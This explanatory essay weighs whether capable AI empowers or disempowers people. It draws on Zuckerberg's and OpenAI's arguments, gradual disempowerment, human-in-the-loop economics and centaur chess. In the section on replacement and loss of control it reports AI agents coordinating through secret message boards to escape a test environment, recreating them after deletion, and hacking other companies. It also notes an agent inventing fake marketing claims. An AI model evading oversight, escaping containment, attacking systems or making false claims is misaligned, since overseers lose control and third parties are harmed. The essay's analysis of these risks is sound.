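# Whether AI gives people more power or less as it becomes more capable

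## What the dispute is about

People disagree about whether they will gain or lose power as AI becomes more capable. Some researchers and companies expect AI to help each person achieve more of what they want. Others expect AI to take over so much of the work that people's choices no longer affect the result. The same event can often support either view, because a tool that does more of the work can help its user achieve more while leaving the user less to do.

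In August 2022, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to describe a computer game about raccoons that go on heists, and he asked an image generator for a screenshot of it. Four years later, as he recounts in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (2026), he gave the resulting paragraph and picture to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, along with about 140 words of instructions typed on his phone. He asked for a 3D game that would run in a web browser and work on small screens, and he told the model to work independently without asking him design questions.

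The model wrote the game, had an image generator make the textures, added a jazz soundtrack and then played the game to test it. Willison had specified none of the rules. The model came up with the limit on how much loot a raccoon can carry, the guards with flashlights and the dog that tracks by scent from the third night onwards. He thought the result was very impressive for a single prompt but mediocre as a game, since it was easy to beat and rather boring. Two days later he gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and got a much better game, as he reported in *Moonlight & Mayhem* (2026).

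In one sense Willison has clearly become more powerful, since his idea got him a paragraph and a picture in 2022 and a program that anyone can play in 2026. Yet his own contribution grew only a little over those four years, and not at all between the first game and the second. The better game came from a different model. His experience helped, since he knew how to give the model a place to publish its work and an image generator. But other people with access to the same models could get a similar game for similar effort, so he gained little advantage over them.

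### The terms

*Empowerment* is an increase in what a person can bring about by their own choice. A café owner who cannot program, but now gets the booking page she wants, has gained some. The person must be able to choose the effect as well as cause it. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The holder could cause enormous effects but could not choose among them. The essay also contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with a person who prompts an image generator, whose role is closer to a curator's. By that standard, Willison, who had asked for his game to be fun, only loosely chose the game he got.

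*Disempowerment* is a loss of people's ability to influence outcomes that matter to them. For example, dockworkers are disempowered when automation means that their strikes no longer stop the ships.

*Absolute power* is what a person or group can bring about, regardless of what others can do. A village doctor who learns to read scans with an AI's help can treat more patients, no matter how good the city hospital becomes. *Relative power* is how much influence a person, or humanity, has compared with other actors, including AI systems. A job applicant who uses AI to send two hundred applications gains no advantage if every rival does the same.

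Absolute and relative power can move in opposite directions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people keep considerable wealth, through investments or state payments, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. It uses the term absolute disempowerment for a future in which people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

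The *human share of the work* is the part of a task, or of all work, that people do themselves. For the raccoon game, that was a premise, the instructions and a few settings. A small share need not mean little power, since someone who commissions a house can decide what gets built without building any of it. But the two are easy to confuse, and they often change together. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described both in a post that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, quotes in One Useful Thing's *Claude Code and what comes next* (January 2026). Karpathy had a sense that he could be "10X more powerful" with the new tools, and he described the programmer's own contributions as "increasingly sparse".

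*Augmentation* means using AI by working back and forth with it, and *automation* means handing it the whole task. Usage data in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) show the contrast in how people produce blog posts and articles. The median chat that produced one ran to 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, a product that lets the model work for long stretches by itself, contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Across all kinds of output, people left more of the decisions to the AI in Claude Code than in chat, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully. The line between augmentation and automation is partly a convention. For example, Anthropic counts a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, as automation because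 the user adds so little.

All these terms can apply to one person or to humanity as a whole, and the answers may differ. *Human empowerment in an AI society* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists an individual's loss of agency and humanity's loss of the ability to steer as separate kinds of disempowerment. In an arms race, for example, every nation acquires stronger weapons, yet all of them end up in a situation that none wanted. Similarly, every firm in a market might do better by delegating its decisions to AI, until no person or group steers the market any longer. Conversely, a handful of people could keep firm control of AI, so that humanity in some sense stays in charge while almost everyone else loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this concentration of power among a few humans from an outcome in which power passes to the AI systems themselves.

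### AI agents and what they can do

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop without waiting for a person between steps, built Willison's game. The model receives an instruction and writes a command, such as one to run code or open a web page. The software around it, which developers call a harness, carries out the command and returns the result. The model uses the result to write the next command, and the loop continues until the model determines that the task is complete. Willison similarly defines coding agents as systems in which a model writes code that tools then run or test in a loop. In the raccoon project, the loop let the model take screenshots of the game, detect that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens, and correct the fault.

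A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so long jobs need extra mechanisms. According to One Useful Thing, when Claude Code reaches that limit, it writes notes on its progress, clears its working memory and resumes from the notes. It can also launch other agents and give each a part of the job. The work isn't limited to programming. The examples in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes one of the company's 2026 models, include filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

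People using AI agents assign a task and inspect the result, rather than checking each answer and asking for the next step as they would with a chatbot. According to Ethan Mollick's *The twilight of the chatbots*, published in One Useful Thing, by June 2026 a quarter of OpenAI's workers had at least four agents running at once in any given week. Mollick compares the user's role to a manager's, and like managers, users may not like everything the agents do for them. In an earlier experiment, he told Claude Code to invent and build a business that would earn him $1,000 a month. It asked him three multiple-choice questions, worked alone for 74 minutes, and produced a working sales website full of fake marketing claims, from which he removed the sales link.

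By December 2026, AI agents can complete software projects from a single instruction that would take skilled people weeks. One Useful Thing reports that in a test by the research group Epoch AI, a model worked alone for 14 hours, using $251 worth of computing, and built a software package that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Stronger models have appeared since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure. In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Models do less well on work that requires judgement. When METR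 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This unevenness is partly due to training. Developers improve models by rewarding success, which works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and much less well where success is vague or slow to show.

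### Where the two framings come from

The idea of the computer as an amplifier of thought is much older than today's AI systems. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He also found that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. A machine that did this work would therefore save him time and widen his choice of problems, which is empowerment in the strict sense.

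Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an estimate, from a study group on Air Force research, that they would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years for the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also wrote that the human operators in some large control systems of his day were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing what engineers had found infeasible to automate.

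Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, used "augmentation" more broadly than Anthropic does. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), it means any increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to achieve this by improving a whole system, made up of a trained person and their language, methods and physical tools. Writing a memo, for instance, takes planning, composing, typing and distributing, plus what he called an executive capability, which selects and orders the steps. A better tool for one step can change all the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, and predicted that its owner would write differently and manage more complicated trains of thought.

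In Engelbart's view, Willison and his agent make up one system, which can do far more than an equivalent system could in 2022. But measuring the whole system does not separate the person's contribution from the machine's. This hardly mattered in 1963, because no tool could plan a memo. Engelbart attributed executive capability to habit, intuition and learned method, but an agent now does much of the planning and ordering he had in mind.

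Two texts from 2025 established the framings people use today. In January, Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, rather than in a sudden takeover. They called this "gradual disempowerment" and claimed it could become permanent. In July, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised each person an AI that is more capable than any human and works for that person's goals.

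The dispute has four sides. Zuckerberg and others hold that AI will make individuals more powerful, because each person will be able to do what used to take a team. Some observers of fields that AI has already entered expect the human share of the work to shrink until people add nothing to what AI does alone. Kulveit and his co-authors hold that once the economy and the state no longer need people, people will lose their influence over both. Others reply that people will remain essential for a long time, because firms and institutions change far more slowly than AI models do.

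## The case that AI will make individuals more powerful

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for individual empowerment in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. He had sketched it a year earlier in a Meta letter on personal superintelligence (AI more capable than any human). Unlike Meta, he wrote in the letter, others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He expected the rest of the decade to decide whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace large parts of society.

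The letter contained little argument. Zuckerberg pointed out that 200 years ago 90 per cent of people were farmers, and that as technology freed them from farming they turned to science, culture and other things they chose. In the essay he explains why he thinks AI will continue this pattern, and he responds to the obvious worries about jobs, crime, government power and the control of AI itself.

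### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will direct AI towards their own goals.
2. AI will matter more for inventing new things than for automating existing work.
3. People's demand for new things has no limit.
4. Compute is finite, so it will go to valuable inventions before it goes to replacing existing jobs.
5. People who all have powerful AI will check one another, and will check firms and governments too.

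Zuckerberg wants people to direct AI because they disagree about what a good life is. In his view, the history of democracy and economics has produced no single objective answer, so neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts could choose well for everyone. He wants developers to align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than with the company's values. As an example of the opposite, he describes a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the ground that standardised testing was unethical, so the user got no benefit from the model's ability to write it.

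His examples of what people gain are mostly from home life. His agent watches him exercise and gives him feedback, and it plans recipes for him to bake with his eight-year-old daughter. In an evening, she can code her ideas and produce videos that would once have taken him months. These are gains in absolute power, meaning they don't depend on what other people can do.

The claim about invention is based on the idea that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but an AI could invent an unlimited number of useful things for them, from a drug for a relative's disease to a better way of running their business. Zuckerberg adds that the great advances have often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, and that many more outsiders would succeed if they all had a superintelligence to work with.

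There is already some support for this. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton describes an August 2026 announcement by Anthropic. One of its unreleased models had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. An employee with no formal mathematical training had asked the model to try and told it to believe in itself. Clearly, people can now start mathematical research without training. But the employee contributed a request and some encouragement, while the model found the mathematics. In cases like this one, the "invention superpowers" that Zuckerberg promises everyone amount to the power to commission inventions, which is closer to being a patron than an inventor.

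The argument relies on unlimited demand because better tools can otherwise put people out of work. For example, ten carpenters might make the 100 chairs a town wants each year. If a new machine lets one carpenter make all 100, the other nine have nothing to do unless the town starts to want something else. Zuckerberg is confident that people will want new things. A generation ago there were no app developers or electric vehicle technicians, and he expects future jobs to include one-person studios that design custom toys and "personal biologists" who formulate treatments for individual patients. He concedes that companies may shrink, but he thinks there will be more of them and predicts higher employment over time.

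New wants don't guarantee new jobs, however, since AI could satisfy those too. Zuckerberg answers that compute will always be finite. Suppose a firm's computers could either replace a bookkeeper, saving $200 a day, or search for a better battery material, which would be worth $2,000 a day. The firm should run the search and keep the bookkeeper, even if the AI would do the books better. Economists call this comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if the better worker has something more valuable to do.

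The reasoning is sound as long as inventing remains the more valuable use of the next hour of computing, which becomes harder to guarantee as compute grows. With a hundred times as much, the firm can run the battery search and still have plenty left over. It will keep the bookkeeper only if it can find many more searches worth over $200 a day for the same amount of computing. Zuckerberg's argument therefore requires the supply of valuable inventions to grow at least as fast as compute, and he gives no evidence for that beyond the general claim that human wants are endless. The argument also leaves open what the bookkeeper would earn. He also treats invention and automation as rivals for compute, when they are often the same activity. Newton remarks that the two go together for businesses. An engineer who uses AI to invent a robot that can unload lorries has also automated the unloading.

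Even if all this went well, people could still be at the mercy of an employer or a government with better AI than theirs. Zuckerberg wants to prevent this through a balance of power like that in democratic institutions, where people with competing interests keep one another in check. He thinks that if a few people or organisations held superintelligence, or if an AI controlled itself, everyone else would be worse off. For the same reason, he considers it especially dangerous for a leading developer to keep powerful models for its own use, however responsible its motives.

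### Whether capability outpaces automation

Zuckerberg describes a race between the automation of existing work and the growth of what individuals can do. He doesn't claim that the good outcome is certain, but he writes that there is "no rule" that automation must be faster. If individuals' capabilities grow at least as quickly, people will be able to do many new things before their current jobs change. A translator might learn to run a small publishing business, with an AI tutor's help, while her clients still pay for translations. If automation is faster, the clients leave first and she has to learn the new trade without an income.

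According to Zuckerberg, "recent statistics" suggest that capability growth could match or outpace automation, though he says only that this "may be more likely". He gives no figures and names no source, so readers cannot check the only evidence he offers on the question that he says decides the outcome.

It isn't obvious what statistics could settle whether AI gives individuals more power. They would have to compare how fast employers hand existing tasks to AI with how fast people become able to do valuable new things, and these have no common unit. Anthropic's division of AI use into augmentation and automation may be the closest available measure, but it only classifies how people work with the model. It doesn't measure whether the user can now do something new, or whether somebody else has lost work as a result.

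Often both are true. When a café owner has an AI make her a booking page, she can do more than before, and the web developer she would have hired loses a commission. Zuckerberg's test measures absolute power, but a person's income depends heavily on their power relative to others. If every café owner can produce a booking page, none of them can make a living by selling one. So individuals' capabilities could grow very fast while less and less of what they can do is worth paying for.

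He also thinks the result depends on which developers lead. He expects a much harder transition if the leaders are companies that focus on automating knowledge work, but thinks giving everyone a personal superintelligence would shift power towards individuals. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to this idea when it appeared in the 2025 letter. He argued that if Meta gives everyone superintelligence, business owners will have it too, and they "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can", as quoted in Futurism. If a business owner wants a smaller payroll, an agent that serves her faithfully will help her cut it. An owner who chooses not to automate may lose out to competitors who do.

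The 2026 essay's only real reply to Adler is the compute argument, which says that an owner would make more money by using compute to invent something than by using it to replace staff. That may be true of a drug company, but the owner of a call centre probably has no invention in mind that is worth more than the wages she could save by renting compute to replace her staff. Meta can decide whom to sell its agents to and how to advertise them, but it has little control over whether customers use them to invent or to automate.

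### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg illustrates the balance of power with a thought experiment about superintelligent lawyers. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, because litigants now often differ in skill and resources.

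Suppose, in a simple model, that a tenant is in a dispute with her landlord that she ought to win. Her score is the merits of her case, worth +2, plus her side's skill minus his side's, and she wins if the score is above zero. Today she represents herself, with a skill of 1, against a solicitor with a skill of 5, so her score is 2 + (1 − 5) = −2 and she loses. If only the landlord has a superintelligent lawyer, with a skill of 100, she loses by much more. If both have one, their lawyers' skills cancel out, so her score is 2 + (100 − 100) = 2 and she wins.

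The two superintelligent lawyers in the thought experiment cancel each other out, as two equally good ordinary solicitors would. The fairness comes from the equality between the two sides, and superintelligence adds nothing to it. AI helps by making good representation cheap enough for the tenant to afford too. That would be a very large gain for people who now go to court alone, and it might not require AI that is much better than a competent solicitor.

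The result then depends on whether access is equal. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. *The Future is for Everyone*, a commentary that shares the essay's title, objects that this stretches the word "access" too far by using it for both a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and the compute required to litigate a major case. If extra compute raises the landlord's lawyer from 100 to 105, the tenant's total falls to −3 and she loses again. How much this matters probably depends on the case. In a quarrel over a deposit, a free agent may find every argument, so more compute wouldn't help. In disputes with millions of documents, where money already matters most, the richer side could put thousands of agents to work.

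The thought experiment also assumes that the lawyers are obedient. The tenant benefits from a skill of 100 only if her agent uses it for her. Zuckerberg believes the market will ensure this, because people won't trust an agent with sensitive matters if it acts against their interests. He concludes that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will by definition have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

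Widespread use of AI agents would prove that people trust them, but not that the agents deserve that trust, because people can only judge behaviour they can check. Anyone can tell that an agent has booked the wrong flight, but a tenant whose agent recommends a settlement can't easily tell whether it was the best one available, since she relies on the agent for legal knowledge she lacks. And if her landlord uses the same model, and it recommends settling too often, comparing the advice they each received won't help her find out.

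In *Human-by-Law* (2026), the economist Will Rinehart makes a more practical objection, replying to a Wall Street Journal op-ed in which Zuckerberg used the same thought experiment. He argues that a superintelligent lawyer is of little use when a human lawyer has to file the motion. He cites research which found that lawyers owe their advantage more to their command of procedure and their institutional relationships than to abstract knowledge of the law. He adds that about a fifth of all jobs require some formal certification. Legislators could change such rules, so his objection is to the thought experiment as a forecast for the next few years. The rules also complicate the wider dispute, because they protect human lawyers' role in court by keeping the tenant's agent out.

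Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. He argues that one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, they would use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems. The comparison with a court is weak here. In court, a judge applies rules to both sides, the parties take turns, and the loser can usually appeal. A hacker can choose when to attack and needs only one unrepaired system.

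Zuckerberg seems to recognise the difference, because his plan for preventing misuse would give defenders more compute than attackers and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also proposes that developers share unfinished versions of new models with the US government, so that it can secure critical systems early. That may well be sensible, but it means that "balance of power" refers to equal access in the courtroom and to a deliberate advantage for the authorities elsewhere.

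Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, accepts the aim but rejects the idea that distribution is enough to achieve it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives his own views, Ball (2026) recalls that the founders of the United States borrowed their picture of balance from Newton's mechanics. In a solar system, moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, so it is far from maximally decentralised. Ball considers a world out of balance if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, or if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom.

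### Replacement and loss of control

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Zuckerberg's plan would produce the opposite of what he promises. Aguirre called Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked why anyone expected to control something exponentially smarter and faster. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and steer the industry towards AI tools that people can control.

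Aguirre and Zuckerberg both want AI to help individuals flourish, and both expect scientific breakthroughs from it. They disagree about whether a system can remain someone's tool once it is much more capable than that person. Aguirre thinks it can't, at least with anything like today's methods, so he would limit how capable and independent the systems become. Zuckerberg would limit how much of the world's AI any one party controls.

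Zuckerberg's essay proposes several safeguards against losing control of AI. He wants many agents with different aims, so that no single system can dominate the others. He wants the "significant majority" of the world's machine intelligence to be directed by people's own goals, even if developers leave some compute to systems that improve themselves. If those systems show signs of harmful behaviour, he wants the developers to coordinate and adjust. These safeguards address the danger that one AI takes over. But people could be replaced without any takeover, if a billion obedient agents each did their owner's work better than the owner could. Zuckerberg's only response to that possibility is his claims about invention, demand and compute, so the strength of Aguirre's charge of replacement depends on whether those claims hold.

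Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, criticizes Zuckerberg in Platformer mainly for treating AI safety as a question of who holds the technology and passing over whether anyone can control it. He thinks recent events have made the question of control urgent. During tests at OpenAI, AI agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment. OpenAI found and deleted the boards, but the agents created them again. An OpenAI agent also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the TV series *House of the Dragon*, where nobody suggests making the world safer by giving everyone a dragon.

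In the essay, Zuckerberg defends the change of subject by rejecting what he calls the conventional view, that with enough time developers could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people's values conflict, so a single system would have to put some people's values above others', and that no technical advance can remove that choice. This is a good argument against letting one AI decide for everyone. It doesn't answer Newton, because an agent that escapes from its test environment serves nobody's values, not even those of the company that built it. If a billion people each owned a copy of that agent, every copy would have the same fault.

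Competition among agents might limit the effects of such faults if different agents failed in different ways. Zuckerberg similarly writes that having several developers, whose models have different values, would strengthen the balance. But he also hopes to deliver Meta's own agents to billions of people. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right that open AI models are important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed.

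Newton's other objection is about irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. On biological risk, Zuckerberg observes that criminals have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would tighten controls on physical materials and speed up the approval of new cures. For AI models themselves, he asks developers to keep reducing the risks and proposes to change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That would be a reasonable policy for fraud or burglary, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone could adjust.

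Newton also notes that the policy proposals, such as faster construction of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, closely fit Meta's commercial interests. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. People who build AI are more divided than the essay might suggest. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, called on the US government to prepare a framework for slowing development.

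### The same promise from OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders have made almost the same case for empowerment. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that power could either be held by a few companies that control superintelligence or be spread among people, and that the second would be much better. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) announced in *Built for broad benefit* the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). They compare personal AGI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, where the novelty of light at night soon wore off but the things people did with the extra hours kept their value.

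Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect the human role to become more important as AI improves, because people will set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide "what is worth doing". OpenAI's own plans suggest that this may leave people only a small share of the work. Its first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. In 1960 Licklider expected people to form the hypotheses, whereas Altman and Pachocki want AI to help test ideas and explore alternatives, and increasingly to automate the research process itself.

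OpenAI is more willing than Meta to give up some empowerment for safety. In April, Altman said he could imagine periods in which people would have to trade some of it for more resilience. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. The gap widened on 30 November, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

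Altman and Brockman argue that perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their reasoning undermines the lawyer thought experiment even if the lawyers are obedient, because a client who understands nothing of her lawyer's strategy can't really direct it. She can only say that she wants to win and then accept whatever the lawyer does.

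The proposed limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Like Zuckerberg's race, this plan compares the progress of machines with the progress of people, but if people fell behind, OpenAI would hold AI back until they caught up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company suggests tracking AI progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models' behaviour. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

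## The case that the human share of the work shrinks towards nothing

Even an AI that stayed within OpenAI's proposed limits could leave its user with very little to do. In a comment on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), the LessWrong user Mitchell_Porter wrote that disempowerment "can actually feel like empowerment". Someone who types a simple instruction and gets back a video or a research report feels more powerful. But the AI supplies all the details, so the person's share of the work shrinks as the results become more elaborate.

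Porter called this fall in the human share of the work "relative disempowerment", a phrase Kulveit and colleagues use in a slightly different sense. Porter did not object to the fall itself. If developers succeed in aligning superintelligence, AI may do more than 99 per cent of everything that happens, in line with what people want in some abstract sense. But Porter saw a danger that this growing help could turn into complete disempowerment, through deception or because the AI's aims slowly diverged from people's own.

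In their post, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt describe threats that weaken their victim's ability to respond, as when a criminal gang intimidates a city's witnesses and corrupts its police. They argue that the point of no return usually comes well before the victim has lost everything. Someone who feels more powerful at every step has no reason to stop before that point. Another commenter under *Disempowerment spirals* added that people may be happy with the goals their own AI pursues and still dislike the world that results when everybody else's AI pursues goals too.

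A small share of the work need not mean little power, though, as with a commissioned house, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same point about people who use AI to write all their code. Anyone arguing that the human role will vanish therefore has to explain why AI would take over the decisions as well as the labour. One possible reason is that people take time to decide.

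### Why the last human step becomes so costly

Suppose an insurer needs ten hours to settle a claim. Reading documents and drafting letters takes nine hours, and an assessor takes one hour to decide whether to pay. If AI does the nine hours' work k times faster and the assessor still takes an hour, a claim takes 1 + 9/k hours.

| AI's speed (k) | Hours per claim | Assessor's part of the time | Claims in 40 hours with the assessor | Claims in 40 hours without her |
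|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 91% | 36 | 400 |

The assessor does the same work in every row. Dropping her step would barely raise the number of claims the insurer settles in a week when the AI is no faster than a clerk, but would raise it elevenfold when the AI is 90 times faster. As long as she spends an hour on each claim, the insurer can't settle more than 40 a week, however much the AI improves. Running many agents at once doesn't help, because their finished files pile up on her desk. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

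The insurer may want to drop the assessor's step even if the decisions get worse. Let q be the average value to the insurer of an unchecked claim, after allowing for mistakes, as a fraction of the value of a checked one. Removing the assessor yields more value per hour whenever q is greater than 9/(k + 9). This threshold is 90 per cent at k = 1, 50 per cent at k = 9 and 9 per cent at k = 90. Removing her would also save her salary, which this calculation leaves out.

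The calculation assumes that more claims are always waiting. If the insurer receives only 20 a week, being able to settle 400 is no use, and removing the assessor saves only her wages. The calculation also assumes that no single mistake is ruinous. If one unchecked decision in a hundred led to a lawsuit costing as much as 200 claims are worth, unchecked claims would lose money on average, and the insurer should keep the assessor however fast the AI became.

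Two participants in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about how common such cases are. An economist who writes as meijer1973 pointed to share trading, where algorithms react in under 10 milliseconds and a person needs about 250, so waiting for human approval would lose the trade. Jonathan Paulson replied that speed matters little in many important decisions, such as whom to hire or how to design a mass-produced item, because it takes a long time to find out whether the choice was good. The economist agreed that people would keep their value longest in these decisions, but noted that only a handful of people make them in a multinational with 100,000 employees.

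The insurer could also skip the hour of checking for most claims. If the assessor examined one claim in ten, a claim would take 0.2 hours on average at k = 90, and the insurer could settle 200 a week. She would do about 1 per cent of the work, measured by how long it would take people to do it all. She might still control the outcome by choosing which claims to examine and changing the AI's instructions when she found a mistake. But the insurer could settle even more claims if she examined only one in a hundred.

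The assessor has the most bargaining power shortly before she loses it. At k = 90, nearly everything the firm produces waits for her judgement, so she can probably ask for a large raise. Anyone who studied her at that moment would conclude that AI had made her more powerful. But waiting for her also gives the firm its strongest reason yet to do without her.

### Human, cyborg and AI periods

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe three periods that a field could pass through as AI improves. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may begin to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so teams of the two outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add almost nothing to what AI does alone, or make it worse. In 2023, they thought that running a company was still in the human period, that programming and trading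 had reached the cyborg period, and that chess and Go had reached the AI period.

They do not expect every field to follow the same schedule. Some may never enter an AI period, and others may jump straight to it. They observe that global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades.

If they are right, people's power over a field rises before it falls, because teams in the cyborg period can by definition do more than people could in the human period. Zuckerberg's daughter coding her ideas in an evening is therefore equally good evidence for lasting empowerment and for a cyborg period that will end. Kulveit and Hadshar thought cyborg periods might be the best time to influence the future, since people would be more powerful than before and it might be too late to change course afterwards. For the same reason, they cared about the order in which fields change. If AI improved negotiation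 between countries before it automated AI research, for example, governments might be able to agree on limits in time.

A commenter under *Cyborg Periods* argued that a person can, in practice, make a team with an AI worse, even though they could always accept whatever the AI suggests. The person's advice might be worse than the AI's 99.9 per cent of the time, and it may be hard to tell which cases are the exceptions. If a doctor is right only once in every thousand times she overrules a diagnostic system, she should stop overruling it unless she can identify that one case.

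The commenter suggested deciding which period a field is in by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, the best plan is to spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, the best plan pays for both people and AI, and would still do so if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, the best plan is to spend it all on AI, and moving even one dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

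Whether a person gets hired depends on whether the next dollar does more good spent on them or on AI. Say a publisher has spent $950 of its $1,000 budget for translating a manual. With the last $50, it could hire a human reviser, who would find mistakes that would otherwise cost it $80, or pay for another pass by the AI, which would find $20 worth. The publisher should hire the reviser. A year later, a better model finds $120 worth of mistakes for the same $50, so the reviser loses the job, even though she is as good as before and her work is still worth more than she charges.

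A worker who has lost her place in the budget might get it back by charging $5. The commenter's definition of the cyborg period includes the tenfold change in price because, without it, almost anyone could stay in the budget by accepting low enough pay. The commenter was also unsure how to classify people who tell a well-aligned AI what they want and whether they like the result. They are a valuable part of the system even in the AI period, but the budget test isn't designed to count them.

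### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. From 2005 to 2008, organisers held eight large "freestyle" tournaments online, in which teams could use any programs they liked. Two American amateurs won the first, surprising those who had expected grandmasters to dominate.

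The study *Modeling the Centaur* cites these tournaments as a case where human-machine teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines. The players reported that they had worked out where they were better than their program and where it was better, although the program was much stronger overall.

The evidence from the moves themselves is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used the chess program Stockfish 4 to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. When Regan added the programs of the next five years, the teams kept their lead in matching moves and came closer to the computers on errors. So even in their best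 years, the teams' advantage was probably small, and it depended on the measure. In 2017 a computer playing alone won a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best human-computer team came third.

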